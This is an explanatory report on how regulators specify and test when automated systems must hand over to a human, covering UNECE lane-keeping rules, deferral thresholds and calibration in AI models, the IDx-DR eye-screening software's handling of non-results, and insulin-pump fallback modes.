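# How regulators specify and test when an AI system must hand over to a human

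## What a duty to hand over consists of

A duty to hand over is a rule that requires an automated system to stop and hand the task to a person once it reaches the limits of what it can safely do. Regulators have written such duties for cars, aircraft and medical devices. How to write them is an open question again for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because people use these models for tasks that no regulator has listed in advance.

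Cars offer an unusually complete example. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which oversees international vehicle rules, covers vehicles that steer and brake for themselves within a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h. If the lane markings run out, the car must immediately show the driver a signal to take over, accompanied by a sound or vibration, and cut off whatever the driver was watching on the built-in screens. It keeps driving in the meantime. The warning must grow stronger within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must start what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the first signal. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It may not move off again until someone drives it.

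A car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, and braking to a stop at that rate of deceleration takes roughly another 160 metres. If nobody responds to the handover request, the car can therefore travel about half a kilometre before stopping, unless it has already slowed down.

Abstention means that a system gives no answer, or takes no action, on a case it could have handled. Deferral means that the system abstains and passes the case, or the controls, to a person. Escalation is a deferral that also signals urgency, such as when a medical chatbot tells a user to seek emergency care.

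Researchers who study language models use "abstention" more loosely. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines it as refusing to answer a query, but also counts expressions of uncertainty, cautious disclaimers, and replies that decline to answer and then guess. Counting replies that also attempt an answer can change a measurement a good deal. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers steered five models towards abstaining and recorded separately whether each reply abstained and whether it attempted an answer. Four models mostly abstained without attempting an answer. The fifth, Qwen 3.5, abstained in 88% of its replies, but it abstained without also attempting an answer in only 28%. A regulator who wrote "the model must abstain" would have to decide whether a reply that does both counts.

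### Handing over, intervening and reviewing

A duty to hand over requires the AI system to detect when it has reached its limits. People often confuse it with a duty to let a human intervene, which relies on the person to notice that something is wrong, or with a duty to have a human review every output, which doesn't require anyone to pick out the hard cases.

The lane-keeping regulation places a duty to hand over on the car and separately gives the driver a power to intervene. The driver can override the car at any time by steering or braking, although the system may weaken or suppress an input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Because that power is of little use to a driver absorbed in a film, the car must recognise every situation in which it has to give control back. A driver who presses the brake firmly enough also triggers a handover.

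Driver assistance works on a different principle. UNECE (2024) states that driver control assistance systems help with steering and speed but do not completely take over the driving, so the driver remains responsible. The system therefore has no responsibility to hand back. Much the same is true when a hospital has a radiologist re-read every scan after the software has finished. Such a rule can be a good one, but it saves little human attention and doesn't show the reviewer which cases deserve the most care.

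The confusion matters in practice because a manufacturer can satisfy a duty to allow intervention by fitting a stop button, even if the product has no way to detect situations it cannot handle.

### The six parts of a handover rule

A complete handover rule has to settle six things, and the lane-keeping regulation settles all of them.

| Part | Question | What UNECE requires of lane-keeping cars |
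|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Under what conditions may the system work at all? | A road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between directions; suitable weather; no relevant fault; a belted and available driver |
| Trigger | What obliges it to hand over? | The end of any of those conditions; a planned event such as a motorway exit; an unplanned one such as roadworks |
| Notice | How does it warn, and how early? | A visual signal plus sound or vibration, stronger within 4 seconds; before a planned event, early enough to stop short of it |
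| Receiver | Who takes over, and can they? | The driver, who must have shown at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movement, in the last 30 seconds |
| Fallback | What happens if nobody responds? | Braking to a standstill, no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand, or at once after a severe failure |
| Test | How does an outsider check all this? | An audit of the maker's safety documents, track tests and public-road tests |

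The boundary, which vehicle engineers call the operational design domain, describes where the system is meant to work, while a trigger is an event the system has to detect while it is running. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between two reasons for a classifier to withhold a prediction, called ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that ambiguity arises where the correct label is unclear, and novelty where the system had little or no training data. For example, a blurred scan is ambiguous, while a scan of a child is novel to software trained only on scans of adults. The software may still report high confidence in its prediction for the child. A trigger that relies on confidence alone can miss such a case, so the rule needs a boundary as well.

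The question of who receives the case gets less attention than it should. In the car, only one person can take over, but elsewhere the system may have to choose among several. In computer science, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes systems that must decide both whether to defer and which expert should get the case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a simple version for labelling images. The software produces a set of labels designed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one label, the software uses it as the answer. Otherwise, it uses the set to pick the human expert best suited to the case.

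The approval authority chooses the parameters of the track tests, so a manufacturer cannot tune the car to a known course. The authority must also simulate a fault in at least one component, but the regulation excludes tests of several simultaneous faults. On public roads, the authority must test the driver's power to override the system, but encounters with roadworks, toll stations or approaching emergency vehicles are only recommended, even though these are the events likely to call for a handover. The authority must separately verify that planned and unplanned events produce a transition demand, the formal name for the request that the driver take over.

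### When deferring is worth the cost

Many systems hand over when their confidence in an answer falls below a set threshold, because they have no observable event, such as a missing lane marking, to react to. A threshold that is too low causes under-deferral, where the system answers cases it should have passed on, and one that is too high causes over-deferral, where it gives people work it could have done itself.

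Two quantities describe the result. For N cases, let g be 1 when the system answers and 0 when it defers, and let e be 1 when its answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then:

coverage = (sum of g) / N

selective risk = (sum of e × g) / (sum of g)

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If software reads 1,000 scans, answers on 800 and gets 16 of the 800 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) interprets selective risk as the chance of a "silent" failure, an error in a case the system accepted. Selective risk excludes the 200 deferred scans, so a maker can lower it by deferring all the difficult ones. Software that answered only the ten easiest scans might have a selective risk of zero. A limit on risk is therefore insufficient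 without a guarantee on coverage, as *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) notes.

Where should the threshold go? The standard answer is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Write p for the probability that the system's answer is correct, L for the cost of an error and d for the cost of a deferral, and let a correct answer cost nothing. An answer then costs (1 − p) × L on average, while a deferral costs d. The system should answer only if

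(1 − p) × L < d

which rearranges to

p > 1 − d/L.

The total cost is the sum over all the cases, so taking the cheaper option each time also gives the lowest total.

Suppose an error carries a loss of 20 and a deferral a loss of 1. The system should then answer when its confidence is above 1 − 1/20, or 95%, and defer when it is below. At 97% confidence, answering has an expected loss of 0.6, less than the loss from deferring. At 90%, the expected loss is 2, twice that of deferring. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so it rises to 99% if the loss from an error is 100 times the loss from a deferral. Applying the rule requires knowing only whether the probability of a correct answer is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a deferral whose loss is a fifth of an error's.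 The threshold is then 80%, so the system should answer whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers use the same arithmetic. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that it will receive 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 95%, the penalty is 19 points. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention then loses 1 point and a mistake loses 20, which is the example above in other units. Training a model to follow the instruction can be hard. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier training method of this type failed to produce distinct behaviour at different targets.

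A regulator that doesn't want to weigh errors against handovers can instead cap the selective risk or set a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which ranks cases by expected error and answers those below a threshold, but the threshold can differ a lot. For example, if half of 100 cases have a 1% chance of error and half have a 9% chance, a 5% cap on selective risk lets the system answer all of them, since the average is exactly 5%. Chow's rule, with an error weighted 20 times as heavily as a handover, lets it answer only the easier half. If each handover counts as 1, the total expected loss is 100 under the cap and 60 under Chow's rule. A drafter could easily confuse requiring the system to be right 95% of the time with requiring it to be at least 95% sure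 of each answer.

Chow's rule also represents the receiver by a single number, d. That number has to include the person's time, the delay and the person's own mistakes, and it presumably rises when too many cases arrive at once. The rule does not cover systems that cannot simply stop. A car at 130 km/h needs a fallback, whereas software that withholds a diagnosis can leave the scan in a queue.

### When the confidence is wrong

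Everything above assumes that p is the real probability of being right. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches that probability, so that, for example, 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. An overconfident system will hand over too rarely even if it follows Chow's rule exactly.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories, asking them to state their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's model stated about 98 on average and was right about 82% of the time. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a system that is 98% confident should answer, because the expected loss appears to be only 0.4 per case, compared with 1 for deferring. At the model's actual error rate, the loss is 0.18 × 20, or 3.6 per case, more than three times the loss from deferring every case. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated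 in the audit's "clean" condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. No model abstained, though the audit gave no credit for abstaining.

One could try to correct for this by measuring how often a model is right at each stated confidence level and applying the threshold to the measured figure. That works only if the stated levels separate good answers from bad ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Such a model has zero calibration error but cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Under the 95% rule, it would never defer if it were right 96% of the time, but would defer every case if its accuracy slipped to 94%. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore pairs the usual calibration score with a measure of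 whether correct answers tend to receive higher confidence than incorrect ones, and a regulator would want both measures.

Calibration can also fail in unfamiliar situations, where a handover matters most. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on culturally specific questions in several languages and found that most were 20% to 50% accurate even when their stated confidence exceeded 90%. Even the best calibrated model had an average gap of 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. This is another example of the novelty problem, and it seems a strong reason not to use a confidence threshold in place of a boundary.

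Improving a model does not necessarily improve its calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A threshold validated on one version of a model therefore needs checking again on the next.

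*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. Separate thresholds help if the errors differ between classes and someone has measured how they differ.

### Law, guidance and standards

Whether a threshold or a ten-second limit is binding depends on the kind of document it appears in. UN Regulation No. 157 is binding law in the countries that apply it, and a car type that fails its requirements does not get approval under it. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties and a start date of 22 January 2021. Agency guidance is weaker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes its guidance documents as its current thinking, which binds neither the agency nor the public, and a company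 may take another approach if it satisfies the underlying law. In practice guidance carries more weight than this suggests. *Comment from Public Member Erika Lietzan* (2020) observes that the FDA's own rules constrain its staff to some extent and that staff take this seriously. Discussion papers rank below guidance. One example is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, open for comment until 19 October 2026, which the agency says is neither draft nor final guidance and sets out no expectations. Technical standards from engineering bodies have no legal force of their own, but a law can refer to them, as Regulation No. 157 does when it names ISO standards for the dummy vehicles and pedestrians in its track tests. Binding texts also change. The requirements described here are from the version of the regulation in force from 4 January 2023, and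 GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a further proposal to amend it, which the carmakers' and parts suppliers' associations put forward in July 2026.

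## Diagnostic software that gives no result

Diagnostic software that reads medical images can withhold a result at two points. Before analysis, it can reject an image that is blurred, too dark or badly framed. After analysis, it can compute a score and report disease above an upper cut-off, no disease below a lower one, and "indeterminate" in between. The band between the cut-offs acts as a confidence threshold, and Chow's rule can set its width. In either case, a patient without a result needs someone who can repeat the test or examine them by other means.

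IDx-DR, a well-documented example, looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it has detected "more than mild" disease. No doctor reads the photographs. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no predecessor on the market. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The maker funded the trial. It has since renamed the product LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*).

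### From a failed photograph to a referral

IDx-DR uses separate algorithms for image quality and diagnosis. The quality algorithm checks whether four photographs, two of each eye, show the right part of the retina with good enough focus, colour balance and exposure. If they don't, it reports within seconds whether the problem is the framing or the image quality, so the operator can try again while the patient is still there. The diagnostic algorithm then looks for signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages, and combines them into a single output, using a threshold that the maker fixed before the trial.

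The software therefore has three possible outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, and insufficient quality. It has no output for a patient whose photographs are clear but whose case is borderline. Because this is a screening test, a borderline patient would be referred to an eye specialist whether the result was positive or indeterminate, so the maker can handle such cases by setting the threshold low. An indeterminate category would matter more for a test whose positive results led straight to treatment.

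In the trial, the operator could try up to three times to get acceptable photographs. If all three attempts failed, the operator gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils, waited until they reached at least 5 mm or 30 minutes had passed, and tried up to three more times. If those attempts also failed, the final output was "insufficient quality".

The first person to receive the handover is thus the operator, who usually resolves it. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), a consultancy's copy of an FDA summary for a later version, also gives the figures for the original software. That software could analyse the first photographs of 533 of 850 patients and the final photographs of 819, so its coverage could be reported as either 62.7% or 96.4%, depending on whether retakes count. The retakes also have a drawback, since 23.6% of patients needed the drops. A regulator that limited deferrals would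 have to specify how many attempts the operator gets first.

Coverage also depends on the camera. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the maker's handheld version, LumineticsGo, uses essentially the same image-quality software, but its camera takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. There is no reason to assume that the 96% applies to it.

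If the retakes fail, an eye-care provider has to take over. The FDA's 2018 decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), includes a warning that clinics should always immediately retest or refer a patient who gets no result. It adds that a patient who still gets no result after the drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract.

The trial data support that warning. Of the 33 patients who ended with "insufficient quality", 10 (30%) had more than mild disease, compared with 25 of the 581 patients (about 4%) whom the software cleared. The FDA's 2022 summary implies a lower figure for the patients with no result, 5 of 31, or 16%. The trial recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, so the rates in an ordinary clinic would probably be lower. Still, a clinic that treated "no result" as "nothing found" would send home patients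 with roughly four to seven times the risk of those the software cleared.

If nobody acts on the referral, IDx-DR has no fallback equivalent to a car braking to a stop. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, and a patient referred after a failed scan has to attend the same sort of appointment. In the maker's 2022 list of outputs, "detected" comes with an instruction to refer the patient and "not detected" with an instruction to rescreen in 12 months, but "insufficient image quality" has no instruction. The update did add an "exam completed" message for when repeated attempts have failed, so the operator at least knows that the retakes are over.

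### What the trial measured

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. The IDx-DR operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. After IDx-DR produced its output, a certified photographer took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes. Three expert readers at a reading centre in Wisconsin then graded the disease by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. Their grades served as the reference standard, the best available measure of who had the disease.

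Of the 892 patients who completed every step, 40 lacked a reference grade and another 33 had no result from the software, so the main results cover 819. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The published headline figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model that adjusts the specificity for the additional high-risk patients. The software gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients with a reference grade, or 96.1%, which the trial called "imageability".

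The trial's formal statistical test was whether the data ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. People often cite the trial as having cleared higher thresholds, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both estimates are above those thresholds, but the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be under 85%.

The target for coverage was looser. The maker planned to show in usability testing that novice operators could capture four good photographs from at least 80% of patients who completed the imaging procedure, so a device that gave no result for nearly a fifth of those patients could have met this target. By 2022, the maker had made coverage, now called "diagnosability", one of three main endpoints alongside sensitivity and specificity, but the FDA's summary gives no pass mark for it.

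The patients missing from the main results differed from those analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues list 120 patients with cloudy or ungradable lenses, and 35 of them (29%) were missing from the analysis, compared with 5% of all other patients. Black patients made up 46.6% of the missing group and 28.2% of those analysed. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but a simple test comparing just those two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.001. These differences can't be attributed to the quality check alone, because 40 of the 73 missing patients lacked a reference grade. Still, the accuracy figures describe an easier group of patients than the one that entered the study.

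A smaller study of consistency had the same limitation. Operators put 24 people through the whole imaging procedure ten times each, and the FDA's summary reports 99.6% agreement between the software's outputs. The analysis left out five of the 240 sets of photographs, all from one person, which had produced "insufficient quality". The same person got a result the other five times. The 99.6% measures how consistent the diagnosis is when the software gives one, but reveals little about how consistently the software withholds one.

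### Counting the patients with no result

Suppose that 200 patients have a disease. The software gives no result for 20 of them and flags 162 of the other 180. Its sensitivity could be any of the following:

- 162/180 = 90%, if the 20 are dropped
- 162/200 = 81%, if they count as misses
- 182/200 = 91%, if they count as referrals.

The right figure depends on what happens to the 20 patients afterwards. If a fraction f of them reach a specialist who finds the disease, the share of diseased patients found is (162 + 20f)/200, which is 81% when f = 0 and 86% when f = 0.5. Some flagged patients may also never see a specialist, but by convention they count as found when sensitivity is calculated.

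Counting non-results as referrals raises the software's measured sensitivity but lowers its specificity. Suppose the software gives no result for 80 of 800 healthy patients and clears 648 of the other 720. Its specificity is 90% if the 80 are excluded but 81% if they count as referrals, because each is a healthy person taking up a specialist's time. Across all patients, healthy or not, the software flags 234 and gives no result for 100. Referring those 100 as well would raise the specialists' workload by 43%.

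Excluding non-results from the sensitivity calculation gives a maker the wrong incentive. Suppose the maker tightens the quality check and 20 more diseased patients get no result. The software would have flagged 10 of them and missed the other 10. It now flags 152 of the 160 diseased patients who get a result, instead of 162 of 180. The reported sensitivity rises from 90% to 95%, even though the software finds ten fewer diseased patients. Whether patients benefit depends entirely on the referrals of those who get no result.

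The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that discarding equivocal results will probably bias estimates of a test's performance. It defines an equivocal result as anything other than positive or negative that a test reports when used as instructed, which is broad enough to include "insufficient quality". It suggests, as one option, calculating every measure twice, once with all equivocal results counted as positive and once with all of them counted as negative. The FDA adds that this may not suit every study and that makers should consult its statisticians. It also recommends reporting how many patients were left out of the final analysis, and how many ambiguous results there were among patients with and without the disease.

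These are recommendations, and the document addresses two routes to market. One is the 510(k) route, under which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The document does not address De Novo requests such as the one for IDx-DR, but the maker of IDx-DR used the 510(k) route in 2022 to replace the quality algorithm.

The 2022 application reran the old and new versions on photographs from the original trial. Innolitics' copy of the summary gives the usual figures, which exclude non-results, along with a "worst case", which assumes that every missing result would have been wrong, and a "best case", which assumes that every one would have been right. Neither case matches anything a clinic could do, because the clinic would need to know which patients were diseased. In the best case, for example, it would have to refer every diseased patient with no result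 and send every healthy one home. The same numbers can be recombined into the two sets that the 2007 guidance suggests. The best-case sensitivity and worst-case specificity count non-results as referrals, and the worst-case sensitivity and best-case specificity count them as clearances.

| Treatment of patients with no result | Original version (31 with no result) | 2022 version (41 with no result) |
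|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Sensitivity 87.4%, specificity 89.5% | Sensitivity 87.7%, specificity 90.1% |
| Counted as cleared | Sensitivity 85.2%, specificity 90.0% | Sensitivity 84.2%, specificity 90.6% |
| Counted as referred | Sensitivity 87.7%, specificity 85.9% | Sensitivity 88.2%, specificity 85.5% |

When non-results are excluded, the new version looks slightly better on both measures. But it flagged two fewer diseased patients, 171 instead of 173, and gave no result to ten more people, so it is slightly worse at finding disease if a clinic fails to follow up the non-results. This is the same pattern as in the made-up example above, but the differences are small and well within the margin of error. The FDA found the two versions substantially equivalent, which seems reasonable.

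The comparison was probably a little unfair to the new version. During the trial, operators stopped taking photographs once the old quality algorithm accepted them. When the new algorithm later rejected some of those photographs, nobody could retake them, as an operator would in a clinic. A retrospective test can check a diagnosis well enough, but it cannot reproduce how operators respond to a quality check while the patient is still there.

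The number of non-results is less certain than it appears in the table. The trial paper has 33, of whom 10 had the disease. Innolitics' copy of the 2018 summary has 33 in one passage and 38 in another. The 2022 summary has 31, and its totals imply that only 5 had the disease. It covers two fewer patients than the trial paper, which cannot account for the drop from 10 to 5, and the drop is not explained in the summary. With the trial paper's counts, sensitivity is 83.2% if the non-results count as cleared, compared with 85.2% in the table. The figure of 173 out of 198 is the same in all three documents. It excludes all patients without a result, so it doesn't depend on how many there were.

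The trial paper and the 2018 summary also report a "worst-case" sensitivity of 80.7%, which assumes that the software was wrong about every patient whose reference grade was missing. This figure does not cover the patients for whom the software gave no result, although readers could easily assume that it does.

### What the FDA requires of makers

When the FDA authorises a new type of device through the De Novo route, it writes "special controls", which are binding requirements for that device and later ones of the same type. The special controls for retinal diagnostic software are in section 886.1100 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, in the government's online edition (eCFR), has the text as of August 2026.

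Several of the controls concern the quality check. The maker must train operators to take good photographs, test whether the training works, and measure how much performance varies with the operator and the camera. The label must explain how to obtain good images and warn that the patient needs to be advised to get follow-up care. Clinical testing must evaluate sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values "across the range of available device outcomes", and the label must summarise performance for each output.

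One could read these last two requirements as covering "insufficient quality", since it is an available outcome. But it is hard to know what the sensitivity of a non-result would be, and the regulation neither mentions non-results by name nor sets a maximum for them. A competitor could in principle meet the controls with a device that gave results for far fewer patients than IDx-DR, as long as the FDA was satisfied with the rest of the evidence. At least one competing device, AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in November 2022, also has "insufficient quality" as a third output, according to Innolitics (2022).

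FDA's more recent advice on AI devices in general, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is a draft labelled "Not for Implementation". In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, its plans for the year to 30 September 2026, FDA's medical device centre put the final version on the B-list of lower-priority documents.

Under the draft, a maker may clean its training data, for example by removing incomplete records. In testing, it should process the data only in ways that reflect what the model will meet in real use, and it should justify any exclusions and its treatment of missing data by reference to what the finished device does. A maker that removed blurred scans from a test set would therefore need a device that also rejects blurred scans. Otherwise the test would leave out scans that the device would process in real use instead of handing over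 to a human.

The FDA asks makers to describe any alert thresholds or operating points that users can change, who may change them, and how a user can tell which setting is active. It also recommends reporting performance at each operating point. This matters for handovers because a hospital that can move a threshold can change how many patients it refers without any change to the software. The draft's advice on describing a device also mentions calibration, but it means regular upkeep by users, not the calibration of a model's confidence.

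In the draft, the FDA treats uncertainty partly as a problem with the reference standard. It says makers should describe how uncertain the standard is, how much the clinicians who set it disagree, and how the makers handled cases where it was equivocal or missing. For IDx-DR, those cases would include the 40 patients without a reference grade. The FDA also wants a description of who interprets the output, what training they need, how much the device automates compared with current practice, and how its output fits into the clinic's work. A maker could state in that description who receives a patient with no result.

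The advice on labels comes closest to a requirement to disclose deferrals. If the loss of an input could prevent the device from producing an output, the label should explain the potential impact on performance. The suggested performance metrics include sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and counts of true and false results, with confidence intervals and a breakdown by patient group. These examples don't include the share of patients who get no result or a test of whether the device withholds results from the right patients. A maker could provide most of this missing information by reporting how many patients with the disease and how many without it got no result, as the 2007 guidance already recommends. For the original IDx-DR, these numbers would be 10 and 23, or 5 and 26, depending on which document is correct.

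## Medical devices that fall back to a safe mode or a clinician

A device that is treating a patient can do harm by stopping, whereas a patient who gets no result from an eye scan is no worse off, as long as someone follows up. If an insulin pump shut down whenever it lost its glucose reading, its user could go for hours without insulin, but if it kept dosing without a reading, it might deliver too much. A handover rule for such a device therefore has to cover who takes over and what treatment continues until they do.

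### Treatment that depends on a sensor

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust treatment in response, such as ventilators that change the oxygen supply and infusion systems that control blood pressure. The guidance leaves time limits and pass marks to the manufacturer.

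A "fallback mode" is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. In the FDA's example, when the sensor on a device infusing a drug becomes disconnected, the device alerts the user and keeps infusing at a preset rate, without feedback from the patient. The screen should show how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, it could exceed a limit on the total dose without detecting it.

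A disconnected sensor is easier to detect than one that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings because of patient movement, gradual drift or interference from surgical equipment. The FDA suggests signal-quality checks and back-up sensors. It also wants devices to warn users when treatment isn't working even though every component is working, for example when a drug has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

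Automation can also hide the signs that clinicians rely on. When a patient's blood pressure falls, a monitor usually sounds an alarm. But a device that keeps raising the dose of a blood-pressure drug can hold the reading steady, so the alarm stays silent while the patient deteriorates. The FDA therefore recommends displaying current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. A clinician could then see that the patient needs more and more of the drug to keep their blood pressure stable.

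When a fallback depends on a person, the maker should consider how long that person needs to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. If an infusion would become dangerous five minutes after a sensor failure, and the device takes one minute to detect the failure, the nurse has four minutes to notice the alarm, work out the problem and act. The fallback mode should not make it harder for the nurse to take over.

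The recommended tests cover both the device and its user. The maker should simulate sensor dropouts, actuator failures and changes in the patient's response, and check that the fallback modes and alarms work. It can connect the real hardware to a computer model of a patient to test faults that would be too dangerous to create in a person. It should also verify that users can carry out the tasks the fallback requires. If the instructions rely on the user to recognise a danger and intervene, the FDA wants results showing that this is an adequate safeguard.

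Simulations may miss some mistakes, such as those caused by automation bias, the tendency to believe automated information without checking it. The FDA therefore recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to real faults. Its guidance gives little help with machine learning. The agency asks makers to describe the model and its training data, but tells them to discuss the design and test plan with it.

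### An insulin pump that loses its glucose reading

Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump worn on the skin. A separate sensor measures glucose, and every five minutes the software predicts the next hour's glucose and adjusts the insulin. Users must still request extra insulin for meals. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) describes what happens when the sensor's readings stop.

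| Time since the last reading | Insulin delivery | What the user sees or hears |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | The lower of two background rates; if delivery was already paused, it stays paused | "Limited" on the app's home screen |
| 1 hour | The lower background rate, including after a pause | Three beeps from the pump; a three-second tone and vibration from the phone or controller |
| Longer | The lower background rate, until readings return or the user switches to manual mode | The phone alarm repeats every 15 minutes until acknowledged; the pump beeps every hour |

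Without a reading, the pump delivers the lower of the rate programmed for manual mode and an "adaptive rate", which the software bases on the user's recent insulin use. If the programmed rate is 0.60 units an hour and the adaptive rate is 0.80, the pump delivers 0.60, or 0.05 units every five minutes. If the adaptive rate is 0.48, it delivers 0.48. Over eight hours, that is 4.8 units in the first case and about 3.8 in the second.

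Choosing the lower rate makes high glucose more likely and low glucose less likely. This seems sensible when the pump has no current reading, since severe low glucose can quickly cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. But too little insulin can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acids in the blood.

The pause is a more awkward compromise. Suppose the last reading was 58 mg/dL, which is low, so the pump withheld insulin, and then the connection failed. The pump can stay paused for up to an hour in total. It then restarts at the lower background rate without evidence that the user's glucose has recovered. The missing-readings alarm sounds at about the same time, so the user has little or no chance to check before the insulin restarts, although the sensor's own app may warn them earlier. Insulet could have set the alarm for 20 minutes, but it would then have sounded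 during many short interruptions, such as when the user's body blocks the signal between the sensor and the pump.

If the user never responds, the pump keeps delivering background insulin, because it has no equivalent of a car's safe stop.

Omnipod 5 can also hand over to the user while the sensor is working. If insulin delivery has been paused or at its maximum for too long, the system sounds an alarm, asks the user to check their blood glucose with a separate meter and enters the Limited state. Older pumps asked the user to switch to manual mode for at least five minutes. On newer pumps, the user taps "OK" after checking. The tap shows that someone has responded, but not that they have measured their glucose.

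The binding requirements are the special controls in section 862.1356 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which cover software that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and commands a pump to deliver them. The FDA wrote them when it authorised a competing product, Tandem's Control-IQ, in December 2019, and FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added them to the code. For lost or faulty data, the maker must:

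- show that safe therapy continues when communication is interrupted, lost or re-established
- provide test results showing that the system handles and logs critical events during an interruption, such as pump blockages
- ensure that the controller operates safely when it receives data outside the specified limits
- keep a record of commands, malfunctions, alarms, the responses to alarms, and lost connections.

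The maker must also provide clinical data and a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely.

The controls set no fixed time like the ten seconds in the lane-keeping regulation. They require measures that are "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so Insulet chose the 20 minutes and the one hour, and the agency accepted them. Another maker could propose different times. The controls also don't expressly require an alarm when the readings stop, although the device must log any alarm it gives. This flexibility makes sense for products with different sensors and drugs, but an outsider can't tell from the regulation how long a pump may run without a reading.

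Most of the published evidence covers the system as a whole. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the original Omnipod 5 software describes a trial in which 240 people used it for 13 weeks after a period on their usual treatment. The share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 52.5% to 68.0% for children and from 64.7% to 73.9% for adolescents and adults. Three people had severe low glucose, which the investigators judged unrelated to the device. One person had ketoacidosis, possibly related to the device, after a suspected problem where the insulin enters the skin. These are good results for the automation, but they combine any time spent in the Limited state with the rest, so they can't show how safe that state is for someone who sleeps through the alarm.

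Insulet tested some of the relevant parts separately. According to Innolitics' copy of the company's summary, software tests showed that the device timestamps critical events, as the special controls require, and a human factors study found that intended users could operate it safely. The same logs could in principle show how long users take to respond to an alarm, and those times would be useful to publish.

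The newest version keeps the same fallback. The Omnipod 6 clearance (FDA, 2026), dated 29 June 2026, includes a trial that compared the new and old systems in 132 people, but no new human factors testing. Insulet changed how the software calculates the adaptive rate, one of the two rates used in the Limited state. The programmed rate is still the maximum, so the change can't raise background delivery above it.

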